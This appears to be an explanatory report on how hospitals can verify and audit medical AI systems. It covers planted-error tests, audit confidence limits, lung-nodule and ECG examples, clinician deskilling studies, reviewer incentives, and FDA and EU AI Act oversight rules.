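People's overall judgment can be unreliable even when each part of the work is easy to judge. If a conclusion depends on ten parts, and people judge each one correctly 95% of the time, they will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. This may be much better than judging the whole at once, but it is a weak basis for releasing a dangerous system.

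Someone also has to put the parts back together. One false step refutes a logical argument, so a debate can concentrate on that step. Evidence about safety is harder to combine because each part yields only a probability, and the parts may share a mistaken assumption, as with the ten papers on a new model's safety. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to combine such evidence.

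### When no specialist knows the answer

Sandwiching can show that help brings non-specialists closer to specialists, but it can't directly show that the same help would work on a task that no human can do. The two situations may differ in important ways, because a non-specialist who asks about contract law lacks knowledge that lawyers have written down and the AI has probably read, while no such writing exists for a question that nobody has answered. Bowman and colleagues similarly note that multiple-choice questions like those in their experiment are common on the web, so their model had already had some training on the task.

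Right answers could also come from sources other than specialists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after the AI's training data ends, so that researchers know the result but the AI does not. For predictions from medical images, the answers could come from patients' records. Researchers could give ophthalmologists a critic or a debate about whether a retina belongs to a male or female patient, and use the records to measure whether the ophthalmologists catch more of the model's errors. This would directly test whether the help works on a task that no expert can do, although no such record exists for whether a superintelligent AI is safe to release.

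## Choosing checks for a system in use and keeping them working

A hospital about to use an AI system can't wait for experiments like these before deciding how to check it. It can work through five steps in order, because an early step sometimes makes later ones easier or unnecessary.

1. Look for a certificate. If the system can deliver something that makes each answer quick to test, test every answer. Someone still has to confirm that the certificate fits the original question.
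2. Ask whether outcomes arrive soon enough to act on. A scan two days later can correct a diagnosis. A death five years later can't, but an auditor can still count it.
3. Measure the people who will do the checking. Give them outputs with planted errors, and record their acceptance rate and error detection rate separately.
4. Choose case checks, system audits or both. Case checks improve accuracy only if the checkers meet the break-even condition. If they can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, the hospital has to rely on audits.
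5. Measure again when the system, its users or the cases change.

None of these steps requires the checkers to be able to do the task. Their ability may well affect their results in step 3, but once the hospital has measured how well they check, it no longer has to guess that from their ability.

The best planted errors are real ones that earlier audits found, because invented errors may be easier or harder to catch. Errors should also be about as rare as in normal use, or the checkers may search more carefully than usual. At an error rate of 3%, it takes almost 1,700 outputs to include 50 errors, so a hospital might spread the test over several weeks. It should use past cases or make sure that someone removes each planted error before it affects a patient.

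### How much an audit can prove

Suppose an auditor checks 300 random outputs and finds no errors. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of drawing 300 correct outputs would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For error-free samples of other sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs, so it would be 0.1% for 3,000 outputs.

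This assumes that the auditor notices every error. If auditors notice 60% of errors, a clean audit shows only that the errors they would notice make up less than 1% of outputs. The limit for all errors is then 1% divided by 0.6, or about 1.7%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 500 clean outputs.

| Errors found in 300 outputs | Upper limit if auditors notice every error | Upper limit if they notice 60% |
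|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.3% |

The 60% is an estimate. If it comes from auditors who caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could be as low as 45%, and the limit after a clean audit would be about 2.2%. Auditors who accept 95% of correct outputs would also wrongly reject about 15 of 300, so someone has to investigate each apparent error before counting it.

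A low overall error rate can hide a serious problem when the condition being detected is rare. If 1% of scans show cancer, a system that never reports cancer is right 99% of the time, and a random sample of 300 scans would contain only about three cancers. To show that the system misses fewer than 1% of cancers, the auditor needs about 300 scans that show cancer, with no misses among them. Some of the sample should come from hospitals and machines that were not represented in the training data, because a system that relies on a shortcut can do well on cases like those it trained on.

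### An AI that marks lung nodules

A lung nodule is a small spot on a chest scan. Most are harmless, but some are early cancers. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that outlines nodules for its radiologists.

Each outline is a partial certificate. But a scan without outlines has no certificate, so a radiologist would have to search the whole scan to confirm that the AI missed nothing.

Outcomes usually come too late to help with the first decision. A follow-up scan can show whether a nodule has grown, but only after months, and doctors order the scan only if someone noticed the nodule. Outcomes are still useful for audits. When a patient later turns out to have lung cancer, someone can check the earlier scan for a nodule that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

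To measure a radiologist's checking, the hospital could take past scans with known diagnoses, add false outlines to some and remove true outlines from others. She might get these results, which are invented:

| What the radiologist sees | Scans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| A real nodule with an outline | 100 | Accepts 95 |
| A harmless blood vessel with an outline | 50 | Dismisses 45 |
| A real nodule without an outline | 50 | Finds 25 |

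She checks outlines well. She is 18 times as likely to dismiss a false one as a real one, so by the break-even condition her check makes the outlines more accurate as long as fewer than about 95% of them were already right. But she finds only half of the nodules that the AI didn't outline. If the hospital had calculated only a single error detection rate, 70%, it would have missed this difference.

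The hospital should therefore have her check every outline, but it also needs a way to catch the nodules the AI misses. She could read each scan before seeing the outlines, because when the breast-screening readers worked without the AI, they found many more of the cancers it had missed. That would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

A cheaper option is to have a second radiologist read 300 random scans on which the AI outlined nothing. If she would notice 80% of nodules and finds none, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% of such scans contain a nodule. This shows whether missed nodules are common enough to justify reading every scan twice, but it doesn't help the patients whose nodules the AI missed.

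### An AI that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram

Suppose the hospital buys a system that flags patients whose ECG suggests heart failure. The flag comes with no proof that it is correct, but if it means that the heart is pumping weakly now, an echocardiogram can confirm that or rule it out within days. If it means that the patient will develop heart failure within five years, the hospital can test the system only on past patients.

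Planted errors are still useful here, although nobody expects doctors to find them in the ECG. The hospital could show doctors the histories of past patients, some flagged rightly and others wrongly, and ask whom they would send for a scan. Their judgement is valuable if they choose 60% of the rightly flagged patients and 20% of the wrongly flagged ones. If the figures are 40% and 35%, it adds almost nothing, and the hospital would then do better to scan every flagged patient. The Taiwanese trial is somewhat encouraging because doctors who saw the alerts seemed to choose well which flagged patients to scan.

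Scanning flagged patients doesn't show whom the system missed. In the Taiwanese trial, the model left about 12,400 patients unflagged. If a hospital scanned 300 of them at random and found no weak hearts, up to 1% of the unflagged patients, or 124 people, could still have one. That is almost as many as the 129 that doctors found among the flagged patients they scanned. Lowering that upper limit to about 12 people would take about 3,000 scans.

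This hospital therefore needs scans to check each flagged patient and an audit of the others. Before it buys the system, it also needs better evidence than it would for the nodule system. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) write that systems whose workings are hard to explain may need more evidence that they perform well. This could include tests on data from several hospitals and a trial in a setting like the one where doctors will use the system.

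### When to measure again

Brady and colleagues also advise hospitals to keep monitoring a system's accuracy after introducing it. Doctors who see one patient at a time can easily miss a gradual decline. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose poor performance had not come to light in routine clinical use. An independent test gave it an AUC of only 0.63.

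The hospital has reason to repeat the audit when it updates the software, installs a new scanner or begins treating a different group of patients. After an update, it should also plant errors that the new version has made, because better systems tend to make errors that are harder to catch.

A change of staff can matter as much as a change of software. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors searched for polyps themselves and used the AI as a backup. Most late-career doctors found the false alarms distracting and stopped using the AI. Thirteen interviews can't establish a general pattern, but they show how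 differently doctors can use the same product.

### What happens to skill when the AI does the work

Doctors who stay in the same job may also become worse at checking AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people stay able to oversee AI by practising the task, and that they lose this practice when the AI does the work. If so, doctors will gradually become less able to check AI that takes over work they used to do. The same risk doesn't arise when AI finds patterns that people can't, such as signs of a patient's sex in the retina, because doctors never had that ability to lose.

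Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared the *adenoma detection rate* in colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer.

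The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was no better than their earlier rate without it.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Budzyń and colleagues point out. The two periods had different patients, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. The centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest falls, which can happen when high initial rates are partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

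Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over decades. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to the AI's prompts. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and less focused without it. A hospital would have to respond differently to each problem, since practice can restore a lost skill but may not make doctors more attentive.

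In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating the fall as a reason to avoid AI. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as deciding what to do about a polyp. They consider this dangerous only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off and separate audits of doctors' work with and without it. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

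A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
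|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. But this doesn't directly contradict the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days. Doctors might search less carefully during a period of AI use and recover afterwards. The inexperienced doctors were also learning during their roughly two years in the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

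A study at a single centre comes closer to the Polish situation, because the centre had AI in only half of its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed the centre's doctors for three years. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, the doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and those who had found the most adenomas at the start improved. The editorial adds that the research team included developers of the AI. The doctors could also have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to the AI.

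These studies give hospitals good reason to measure how well doctors work without AI, but they don't establish that using AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

The choice of measure also matters. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same three-year study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the AI as with it. It suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny polyps and away from dangerous ones. If so, the adenoma detection rate could improve in an audit even though patients were worse off.

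An audit of later cancers would be more informative. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports on one that used American health records. Patients who had AI-assisted colonoscopies developed bowel cancer between examinations at nearly half the earlier rate. This is encouraging, but because the comparison is with earlier practice, other changes in care may explain part of the difference.

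### Where future checkers come from

A hospital can give its current radiologists practice without AI, but it also needs new radiologists. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes producing a first version of some work from judging whether it is right. If people learn to judge work by producing it, employers who give junior work to AI will eventually run short of people who can check what the AI produces.

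The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a country has 100 senior specialists, 3.3% of them leave each year, and training takes 10 years. If the country halves its intake of trainees today, it will still have about 100 specialists in 10 years, but about 86 in 20 years and 76 in 30, and the number will slowly approach 50. Once the shortage is noticed, training replacements will take another decade.

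Gan says that this prediction is untested. He found that employment had grown more slowly in office occupations with more production work, but this pattern began by 2012 and did not clearly strengthen after 2022. A test showed no fall in the employment of young workers, though it couldn't detect changes in hiring.

AI can also strain existing checkers immediately by producing more work. In Gan's example, software checks 20% of outputs and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% are checked. If the AI then produces twice as many outputs, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share checked falls to 40%. If software can check everything, as with formal proofs, the share stays at 100%.

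### Why attention fades as AI improves

Even checkers who have kept their skill may stop using it when the AI is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer (summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

A simplified example shows why. Suppose checking an output takes effort that a reviewer values at $2, and her employer pays her a bonus for each error she catches. If one output in 10 is wrong and she always catches the error, a bonus of $20 covers her effort. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the bonus has to be $2,000. With a smaller bonus, she would do better to approve everything unread, and her employer would rarely find out.

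Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, or give up on human checks and accept occasional failures. Oversight takes less effort when the AI is predictably weak on certain kinds of case, because people can concentrate on those.

The employer could also plant an error in one output in 20 and pay the checker $40 for each one she catches, which would keep checking worthwhile for her however accurate the AI becomes. The employer should deduct something for each correct output she rejects, or she could earn the bonuses by rejecting everything.

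Small differences between checkers can also lead to very different behaviour. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how many of her tasks to give to an AI and how hard to check its work. When she catches an error, she redoes the task herself. Each task she delegates changes her net benefit by the same amount, so if delegating one task makes her better off, delegating all of them is better still. She therefore delegates everything or nothing, and a tiny improvement in her checking can switch her from one to the other.

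Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a worker who succeeds at 75% of tasks and an AI that succeeds at 65%. The table shows the model's predictions when doing a task takes the worker 1 or 2 units of effort, using the paper's values for the other gains and losses.

| Worker | What she does | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of 1, checking ability just below the tipping point | Does every task herself | 75% |
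| Effort of 1, checking ability just above it | Delegates every task and catches about 35% of the AI's errors | 74% |
| Effort of 2, poor at checking | Delegates every task and checks nothing | 65% |

The first two workers are almost equally good at checking and get almost the same results. But the first practises the task every day, while the second does it only when she catches an error. If practice maintains the ability to check, the second will soon be worse at checking than the first. The third worker's results are 10 points worse than before she had the AI. She is still making the best choice for herself, because she values the effort she saves more than the successes she loses.

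Real workers probably don't weigh their choices as exactly as the model assumes, and they may delegate only the easier tasks. Still, the model gives employers a reason to monitor how people use an AI as well as how well they can check it. If people know they are being tested with planted errors, the test may show what they can catch, but not whether they check the AI's work on an ordinary day.

### What American and European rules require

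The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a lot of medical software as medical devices. Software that advises health professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, gives the example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in published guidelines. A doctor can check the listed treatments by comparing the details with the criteria. The FDA also recommends telling doctors how the developers tested the software and on which patients. This information helps doctors decide how far to trust the system in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is right.

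The FDA does not consider the review condition met when a decision is time-critical, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review and automation bias gets worse under pressure. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

The FDA regulates both the nodule system and the ECG system as devices, because another condition of the exemption rules out software that analyses medical images or signals such as ECGs, however well anyone can check its answers. Software that summarises a radiologist's written findings may avoid the device requirements, but not if it also analyses the image.

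Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, as the World Economic Forum article notes.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

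Article 14 sets no minimum error detection rate. An organisation could train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button without finding out how many errors they catch. The World Economic Forum article proposes that the rules should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system, and that overseers should regularly practise without it. A planted-error test could demonstrate this ability for either of the hospital's systems, but practice without the AI would help only with the nodules, because no cardiologist could ever do the ECG system's job.
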